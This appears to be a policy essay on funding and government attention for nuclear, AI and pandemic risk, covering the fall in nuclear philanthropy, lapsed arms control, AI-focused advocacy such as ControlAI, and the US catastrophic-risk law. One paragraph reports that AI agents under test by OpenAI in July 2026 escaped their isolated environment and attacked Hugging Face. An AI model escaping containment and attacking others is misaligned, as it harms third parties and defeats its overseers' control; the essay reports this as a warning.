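The Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants, shows a later fall in funding for nuclear issues, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question written in about 2022. Comparing those two years exaggerates the decline. The total for 2016 was only $45.9 million, so 2018 was unusually high, and the 2021 total may have been incomplete because foundations can be slow to report grants. *The Changing Landscape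 of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used the same database and put the normal level at about $47 million a year. A drop from a little under $50 million to around $30 million is probably a fairer estimate.

MacArthur supplied about $15 million of the $47 million. In 2015 it had made nuclear security one of its "big bets", aiming to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. It later decided to leave the field, and paid out a last $30 million by the end of 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* quotes the foundation's explanation that it had no "line of sight" to its goal. An evaluation in February 2021 had reached a similar conclusion.

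In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, Kimball asked why the foundation did not choose a more achievable nuclear goal instead of leaving. The question is reasonable, because the evaluation assessed one strategy, and failure to eliminate uranium and plutonium stockpiles is little evidence of whether grants for crisis communication work. The exit was also hard on small organisations. MacArthur had provided a quarter of the $1.6 million budget of Kimball's association. In 2024 Rachel Bronson, who led the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, still called the withdrawal disruptive in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

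Longview planned to replace much of the money. In 2022 it expected to give about $10 million a year, which Toma calculated would reduce the gap after MacArthur's exit to $5 million. But FTX, whose founder was expected to provide the funds, collapsed that November, and Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023.

The next attempt was a consortium led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded nuclear work since the early 1980s. The foundation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) lists Longview, Founders Pledge and the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens as partners. Together they pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, about a third of what MacArthur used to give annually.

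In its first round, the consortium chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and will give them a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview supported ten of them. One, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will study whether inspectors could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit. Another, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, will model the effects of nuclear war, including those that soot researchers disagree about.

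Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) shows that Carnegie paid about $3 million of the consortium's $5.44 million, which it might well have spent on nuclear work anyway. The other funders contributed about $2.5 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the first round attracted more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of that amount. Longview is raising money and has a reason to call proposals promising, but even if only a quarter deserved support, the consortium turned away about $12 million of good work.

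### What small budgets have changed

Governments spend vastly more on nuclear weapons than donors spend on reducing the danger from them.

| What the money pays for | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Nuclear forces of all nine nuclear-armed states, 2025 | $118.8 billion |
| American nuclear forces, 2025 | $69.2 billion |
| American government programmes against nuclear theft and proliferation | roughly $2.5 billion |
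| Private grants on nuclear issues, 2021 | $27.2 million |
| Private grants for unofficial talks involving the United States | $1 million to $4 million |

The first two figures are ICAN's estimates, reported in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). The last comes from Founders Pledge, one of the largest funders of such talks. At the 2025 rate, the United States spends $27 million on its nuclear forces every three and a half hours.

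Advocates don't need to match these sums, because persuading a government to change a policy can cost far less than the policy itself. The best example comes from November 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had just failed to win support in Congress for $1 billion in aid to Moscow. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, then briefed Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar on a Carnegie-funded study of what might happen to the weapons. Within weeks Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million helping to secure and dismantle them. Over the next two decades the Nunn–Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. MacArthur says its early grantees contributed too.

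Nunn was already worried about Soviet weapons and might have found another way to act. Persbo and Seyle also quote Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice-president of MacArthur, who said in 2001 that many analysts doubted private support had "a major impact" on the end of the Cold War. A foundation could hardly have influenced that as much as Mikhail Gorbachev did, but it is much easier to believe that funded experts helped shape one American law when senators were looking for a plan.

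More recently, NTI pressed the United States to carry out a fail-safe review. Congress required one in the defence authorisation act for 2022, and the review ran from 2022 to 2024. NTI credits its own campaign, which is plausible because Nunn had been promoting the idea and still had influence with the committees that write defence law. The review reduces risk only if the Pentagon fixes the weaknesses it found, which outsiders can't easily check. NTI has since held workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts. It also sees its influence in a Chinese government paper of November 2025 that mentions preventing accidental launches, though China could have had other reasons for including this.

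MacArthur's big bet is the clearest failure. The foundation gave $104 million to 87 organisations, but nuclear-armed states still hold well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Success depended on several governments giving up material they considered essential to their security while relations among them were worsening. By contrast, Nunn–Lugar needed a law from one legislature and the co-operation of countries that wanted help. The comparison suggests that a small budget works best when a government already wants to solve a problem but lacks a worked-out plan.

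Even a success may not last. In 2022 Toma named three recent achievements to which the nuclear community had contributed: a series of summits on securing nuclear material, the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia. None is still in operation. The summits ended in 2016, Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, and New START expired in February 2026. Nunn–Lugar's results were harder to reverse because it had helped to destroy missiles, which later presidents could not easily rebuild.

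### Arms control in late 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left no treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. By then it had already lost much of its value, because neither side could properly check the other's numbers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

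Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. This was a severe defeat for the Arms Control Association and its allies. Their proposal would have required almost nothing to carry out, and Russia had already said it agreed, but they still could not persuade the White House.

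Negotiations on a replacement have not begun. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that six months after the treaty expired, the United States and Russia were not even discussing arms control. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that in September the Kremlin's spokesman argued that talks should have started "yesterday". Russia had suspended the treaty itself, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his statement.

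On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration at a meeting in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. Kimball notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022. The five have also held a formal dialogue since 2010 without results on arms control. The Shenzhen declaration therefore adds little unless officials follow it with negotiations.

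The world's stockpile is now a little over 12,000 weapons, about a fifth of what it was when Ploughshares began. But much of the recent decline came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, and the number of weapons ready for use is rising. In 2025 nuclear-armed states moved more warheads from storage onto missiles and bombers, according to CP24's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new arms race* (2026). China is adding to its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also counted six wars between states in 2025, up from three the year before.

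The informal ban on explosive testing has held so far. The United States last tested in 1992, and NTI's July 2026 report says only North Korea has conducted such a test this century. Former Trump officials began calling for new American tests in 2024, so NTI organised opposition in Nevada, the only state with facilities for them. It recruited the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce, the casino resorts' association, veterans, and people harmed by earlier tests. In 2025 the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution asking the federal government to keep the moratorium.

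The resolution was not binding, and in October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. No one can tell how much Nevada's opposition mattered. Unlike supporters of the $30 billion pandemic plan, the campaign found a group of voters and businesses who knew they would be harmed and were prepared to say so.

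Recent American defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set defence policy, both help and hinder risk reduction. One required the fail-safe review, and the act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear launches. But Congress has also repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of its land-based missiles or to deploy fewer than 400 of them. The ban on lowering alert levels conflicts with one of Shulman and Thornley's recommendations, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. The ban's supporters in Congress believe that missiles ready to launch deter an attack, while critics fear that a president could launch them in response to a false alarm.

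### Government attention to nuclear forces and to nuclear risk

Governments can give more attention to nuclear forces while giving less to reducing nuclear risk, so their attention to nuclear weapons is not enough reason to leave nuclear war to others. ICAN estimates that American spending on nuclear weapons rose by about $12.4 billion in 2025 alone, more than the $10 billion Shulman and Thornley would spend on nuclear risk reduction over ten years. In 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired without a replacement.

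Supporters of deterrence would reply that strong nuclear forces prevent war, so spending on them should count as risk reduction. They may be right about some of the spending. New communications equipment can make an accident less likely, and submarines that an enemy cannot find reduce the pressure to launch first in a crisis. But much of the money goes to replacing existing missiles, bombers and warheads, and the size of that budget doesn't show whether enough people are working on false alarms or on how to stop a war once it has started.

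Governments also pay for measures plainly meant to reduce nuclear risk. The United States spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on preventing theft and proliferation, almost a hundred times all private grants in the field in 2021, so comparing only philanthropic budgets makes nuclear risk look more neglected than it is. Those programmes mostly keep nuclear material away from terrorists and from countries that don't yet have weapons. They do much less to prevent a war between the United States and Russia or China, which is the nuclear danger most likely to threaten civilisation.

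Some work to reduce nuclear risk has very little support. Unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers can continue when formal diplomacy has stopped, and participants can explore ideas that a government would not yet propose. Such talks involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year, so another $1 million would increase the total by at least a quarter. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* makes a similar case for "right of boom" measures, which are meant to limit a nuclear war after the first weapon is used. Stopping a war after two explosions instead of two thousand could save billions of lives. But planning for a limited nuclear war can look like accepting one, and the Founders Pledge piece suggests that funders may have avoided these measures for ideological reasons.

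Toma adds that governments need an outside check because they pursue their own national security, which can conflict with everyone else's interests. A ministry may also be reluctant to pay for research that questions its own weapons or plans. This is a good reason for private funding, though it doesn't show how much would be enough.

It is harder to show that more money would change anything. A shortage of proposals did not cause the failure to replace New START, and another $10 million for think tanks would probably not have changed Trump's mind. Results are also hard to measure, because no day without nuclear use can be credited to a particular grant. In *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), James McKeon, who works on Carnegie's nuclear grants, told Axios that "it's a success every single day that a nuclear weapon is not used", but that his foundation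 wanted to be more specific. The best case for funding the field during a bad period is that experts may be ready with a plan when a government next wants one, as Carter was in 1991. Toma feared that MacArthur's exit would drive out experienced people for good, and the field can't quickly replace them.

The claim that governments already have nuclear war covered therefore doesn't justify a government neglecting risk reduction. It is also too broad to guide donors, who can still find work with very little funding. It makes more sense as advice to an advocacy group that specialises in AI, because a new nuclear team there would have to compete with organisations that have spent decades getting to know the relevant officials. Existential-risk donors have mostly funded such organisations instead of creating new nuclear lobbies, which is probably the better use of their money.

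## The case for concentrating on AI

An advocacy group that knows AI well has a practical reason to leave nuclear policy to older organisations. Supporters of an AI focus go further and argue that most of the people and money devoted to existential risk should go to AI. Their argument has five premises:

- AI accounts for the largest share of existential risk.
- AI is the most urgent of the dangers.
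- Governments have less established machinery for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war.
- An extra advocate, researcher or million dollars achieves more on AI than on the other dangers.
- Legislators respond better to one message than to a list.

A donor deciding whether to concentrate on AI mainly needs the claim about extra effort to be true. An advocacy group could accept only the claim about messages and still have a reason to specialise. The argument is less useful to governments, because even if AI is the largest and most urgent danger, that is a reason to do more about AI, not to do less about pandemics.

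### Two organisations that narrowed

*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explained in 2025 why 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice, would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also researched careers in fields such as biosecurity and nuclear policy. It now thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a few years, that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were set, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people find jobs doing so.

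The organisation said it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. It accepted that this would leave those fields more neglected, and it invited others to start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs in other fields, though it set a higher bar for including them. Listing an extra job takes little time, whereas each new article on another subject would have displaced one on AI. Biosecurity still fell within the organisation's focus where it affected how well the arrival of AGI would go.

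When 80,000 Hours posted the plan on an effective altruism forum, one reader objected that nobody could quickly replace a careers service with 13 years of experience and a trusted name. The reader wanted the AI work to have a separate brand. A staff member replied that the organisation had considered a second website, but that the harder question was how to use its existing staff and audience.

80,000 Hours' later *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* added a new problem near the top of the list, the use of AI to seize power, and moved nuclear weapons under great-power conflict, because nuclear war is a large part of what makes such conflicts dangerous. This classification is defensible, although an accidental launch in peacetime or a war between India and Pakistan fits it badly. The same piece calls the focus on AI "a significant bet" that could fail if AI progress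 stalls or the risks turn out to be smaller than expected.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, still lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as its concerns, but its main campaigns are now about AI.

| Date | Project | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open letter on AI research priorities, and AI safety grants funded by Elon Musk | AI |
| 2016 | Conference at which Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that it would divest its pension fund from makers of nuclear weapons | Nuclear war |
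| 2017 | Scientists' open letter supporting United Nations talks on a nuclear ban | Nuclear war |
| 2019 | Award to Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons | Engineered pandemics |
| 2022 | About $4 million in grants for research on the effects of nuclear war | Nuclear war |
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems | AI |
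| December 2024 | First index grading AI companies on safety | AI |
| October 2025 | Statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence | AI |

The institute has worked on AI from the start, so the main change is that its large projects on the other dangers became rarer. It still gave its 2023 award to the makers of two films about nuclear war. Lack of money does not explain the change, because the institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, enough to work on all three dangers. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, gives a simpler reason in an endorsement on ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI*, where he writes that of humanity's greatest threats, "None is more urgent than uncontrolled AI."

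### The largest risk

Ord and both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament ranked AI first as a threat to humanity's survival. If they are right, a dollar spent on nuclear risk does as much good as a dollar spent on AI only if it removes a much larger fraction of the danger. That fraction must be five times as large by the tournament's estimates and a hundred times as large by Ord's.

The main objection is that nobody knows the ratio between the risks, and that it can reverse when the comparison includes catastrophes that leave survivors, as it did for the superforecasters. Supporters of an AI focus can reply that this uncertainty does not make the risks equal, and that forecasters who disagreed about nearly everything else still ranked AI first for extinction. That reply is much weaker for people who mainly want to protect those alive today.

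Some people from nuclear policy who now worry about AI claim only that the two dangers are similar in size. A former British defence secretary, who used to regard nuclear war as the most dangerous threat facing humanity, wrote for the defence think tank RUSI that superintelligent AI is "analogous in scale". If they are right, that is a reason to work on both threats.

### The most urgent risk

The argument from urgency depends on how long it takes to prepare. If a country needs four years to pass a law and staff a regulator, and waits two years to start, it will not be ready for a dangerous AI system that arrives in five years. Nuclear war could happen in any year, so delaying work on that risk by a year loses roughly a year of protection, whereas the same delay on AI could mean missing the only chance to set rules before dangerous systems exist.

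The danger seemed closer after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice the escape (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The attack did not threaten humanity's survival, but it showed that a leading developer could lose control of a system during a test.

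But forecasts of when AGI will arrive are uncertain. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed its wording from AGI "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gave neither period a probability above one half. A delay of a few years would leave more time for AI policy, but also more time in which a pandemic or nuclear war could happen first.

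The forum reader made the stronger objection that short timelines make other work more urgent too. If AI will transform the world within five years, specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity need to do their best work during those years. The staff member agreed that such work remained important and claimed only that the organisation's own next efforts would do most good on AI. Because that claim covers only one organisation, it gives a health ministry no reason to postpone preparing for a pandemic.

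### Government machinery for AI

When the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, governments had far fewer institutions and agreements for dealing with AI than for pandemics or nuclear war. The United States had the CDC and BARDA for epidemics, and weapons laboratories, inspectors and a treaty for nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States announced their first institutes for testing advanced AI only that November.

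By late 2026 the American government was intervening in AI far more than its stated dislike of regulation would suggest. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on access to the most capable models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies must also design a framework under which developers can ask whether an unreleased model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

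Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

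Outsiders cannot see what rules guide these decisions. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only" and reports that officials completed it in August without publishing it. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), but the administration was still refusing in early November. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made through decisions about individual companies.

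On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies reached an accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump then announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The White House also expects it to prevent too much regulation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

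The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX attended the meeting and agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is "nonbinding", according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so it does not legally require the companies to meet these deadlines.

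The American government therefore no longer ignores AI, but it still has little established machinery for dealing with it. A later president could withdraw the order and the benchmark, and the companies could abandon their promises, whereas BARDA exists under an act of Congress. AI policy is still behind policy on the other dangers, but the gap has narrowed, partly because New START and many provisions of the pandemic preparedness act have expired since 2023.

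### Attention to AI and attention to extinction

Most of the new federal attention to AI concerns hacking and competition, not extinction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the June order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. A benchmark of cyber capabilities shows how much damage a model could do to computer networks, but not whether the model would resist being shut down. The auditors might examine that, but only if the standards due in January require it.

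Congress has paid more attention to extinction, though only in bills. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

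Bernie Sanders went much further in September 2026, announcing a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also create a cabinet-level department for AI, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

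*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition could arguably cover models already on sale, which would give every large AI company a reason to fight the bill. Neither bill has become law, and supporters will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

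*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that policymakers still worry about "the wrong risks". The author, an advocate who admits to having a personal stake, is partly right, since few officials have made preventing extinction their goal. But powers acquired for one purpose can serve another. If the government can test a model before release and block it, it can use that power whether the model is good at hacking or nobody can control it.

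AI policy in general is therefore no longer neglected, but policy on losing control of AI still is. Wealthy technology donors were also already giving heavily to work on AI risk while nuclear funding shrank. Donors who fund AI because it is neglected should therefore ask which part of AI policy a grant would pay for.

### Meetings, signatures and laws

ControlAI has the best-documented record of lobbying only on AI. It campaigns to ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing British politicians in late 2024. By May 2026, about three staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed a statement that cites the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation.

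These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, in which lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. About half of the politicians who had not already supported the cause signed after a briefing. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45. Emails from the public had much less effect. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

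The first supporters were the hardest to find. García Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that growth became easier after 40 or 50 had signed, because they introduced colleagues. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes, so the growth was not all due to the campaign's methods.

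ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, the researcher who leads the work, briefed 34 of them in February 2026. More than 30 have backed a call for Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligent AI with "trust but verify" inspections, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI (2026) says its work also led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute testified.

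The Center for AI Policy began pushing in Washington in 2023 for a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

| Result | ControlAI in Britain | ControlAI in Canada | Center for AI Policy |
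|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | More than 160 meetings | More than 120 lawmakers | More than 400 staff meetings |
| Public supporters | More than 125 | More than 30 | Did not run a comparable statement |
| Legislative text | An amendment and a bill | None known | Edits to three draft bills |
| Changes in law | None | None known | None known |

The British legislation shows that gathering signatures is far from passing a law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs supported it. Sobel later wrote an article for PoliticsHome urging the House of Lords to take it up. In September he introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to make developing superintelligence a crime. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes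 that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support Sobel's bill but is "exploring" narrower measures.

ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who have little control over what becomes law. In May 2026, only about 46 of its supporters were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. lgonza found in official records that, over much the same period, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. Friends of the Earth needed far wider support for its Big Ask campaign, which preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion, although signing a motion commits an MP to less than signing ControlAI's statement does.

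This record does not show that extra effort on AI achieves more than extra effort elsewhere. lgonza concludes that funding ControlAI's briefings is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence, but the comparison measures how quickly campaigns recruit politicians rather than how much they reduce that risk. A million dollars might achieve more if spent on unofficial talks between nuclear powers, which have little funding.

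Supporters can fairly answer that 16 months is too short a test. The Big Ask took three and a half years to produce a law, even though most politicians already accepted climate change when it began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The Nunn–Lugar programme suggests that a small group can matter a great deal if it has a plan ready when a government wants one. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and Sobel already had an amendment that would give ministers similar powers.

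The Center for AI Policy's closure shows the risk of relying on this answer, because a group has to survive until the opportunity comes. The center hired too fast and its staff disagreed about strategy, but donors' preference for research may also have contributed to its problems. García Martínez cites an estimate that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. If that is right, a donor who accepts the case for concentrating on AI may do more good by funding advocacy than by funding more research.

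### One message or a list

Staff and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it, but more than a hundred politicians did. This is good evidence that a frightening message need not put legislators off. It is weaker evidence that a message about one risk works better than a message about several, because nobody has briefed comparable politicians on AI, pandemics and nuclear war together and counted the signatures. The eight campaigns in the comparison don't help either, since none covered several catastrophic risks.

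ControlAI's British statement repeats the 2023 call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but simplifies it by dropping the reference to pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI still tells visitors to its website that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", though its campaign doesn't call for any action on nuclear war.

A short message can also attract people who want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Investment in British AI is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but most people would not expect a campaign about extinction to ask for it. Politicians who signed the statement endorsed binding regulation but may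 disagree about whether that should mean a ban.

A message that works in a private briefing may not work in public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI's briefings but argues that campaigners who want voters to organise and write letters should begin with harms people already care about. A campaign could stop leading with extinction and still work only on AI, but it would then have to explain why its policies, which deal with future superintelligence, are the right answer to deepfakes or lost jobs.

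A group that works on several dangers does not have to mention them all at every meeting. NTI, for example, has lobbied for the fail-safe review and for DNA screening as separate measures. Specialising probably helps a new group more than an established one. NTI already had the contacts of its co-founder, former US senator Sam Nunn. ControlAI started with three staff and no contacts, but by specialising it could practise the same explanation more than a hundred times and become known for one request.

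## The case for one policy covering all catastrophes

Supporters of all-hazards policy think governments should plan for breakdowns such as a year-long power grid failure, whatever the cause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative can lobby for fail-safe reviews, and ControlAI for a ban on superintelligence, without working out how a country would feed itself during such a failure. Sepasspour argues in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* that governments often deal with one catastrophic risk at a time and so miss measures that would reduce several at once. Sepasspour co-founded Global Shield, which asks governments to assess and prepare for the worst dangers together.

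There are four arguments for a single policy. Different catastrophes damage the same systems, such as food, power, communications and the continuity of government (a state's ability to keep working after losing leaders or offices). A single assessment of all the dangers can reveal gaps that separate agencies miss. Estimates of the dangers are so uncertain that spreading effort across all of them seems safer. And a broad agenda can attract legislators who doubt one of the risks. The United States put part of this approach into law in 2022, so there is now a record to judge it by.

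### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022 with another Republican, John Cornyn, and two Democrats, Gary Peters and Maggie Hassan. Peters chaired the homeland security committee, which handled the bill, and Portman was the committee's senior Republican. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the bill and called governments "woefully unprepared" for major disasters.

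The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would have required the president to form an interagency committee on these risks within 90 days and give Congress a strategy for protecting civilians within a year. The president would also have had to report on whether existing plans for the continuity of government would survive a global catastrophe, and propose a budget for improving them.

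Congress passed a weaker version inside the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2022. This version leaves out the interagency committee and the continuity report. It gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must coordinate with 16 sets of officials across the government. The law gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. Portman, the bill's main sponsor, retired from the Senate 11 days later, so he was no longer there to make sure it was carried out.

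The definitions in the U.S. Code are close to those researchers use, but they set no minimum number of deaths for a global catastrophe and limit existential risk to human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would not count as existential. The act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats". The original bill required harm to civilisation on a global scale, but the final text also includes anything that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a months-long blackout in one country might qualify. The act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and abrupt climate change. It does not name AI, which comes under "emerging technologies".

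The act imposes four duties.

| Duty | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks for Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND published an assessment in 2024 |
| Add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans | None | None known |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after the strategy | None known |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | None known |

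The strategy would be the most useful of the four in a disaster. It has to explain how the government would provide food, water, shelter, sanitation, health care, basic communications and public safety. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that much of the country's infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces can't help because of war or another reason. These conditions would severely test most emergency plans, which assume that help will arrive from somewhere else.

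But the strategy has no deadline, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report depend on it, so FEMA can postpone all three without breaking the law. The public might also learn little about an exercise, because the government does not publish the results of its national exercises, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The exercise Legis1 describes simulates a major cyber incident, which is narrower than the situation in the act.

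### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit, runs for the department. For *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) searched research databases for unclassified studies of six hazards. They summarised the findings on how likely each hazard is, what its consequences would be, what drives it, whether it would grow over the next decade and what could reduce it.

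| Hazard | Risk over the next decade | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Rising, by an unknown amount | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Rising | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | Rising | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
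| Climate change | Rising | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades |
| Supervolcanoes | Steady or falling | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, but with gaps in the geological record |
| Asteroids and comets | Steady or falling | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | A record of past impacts, plus observations of nearby objects |

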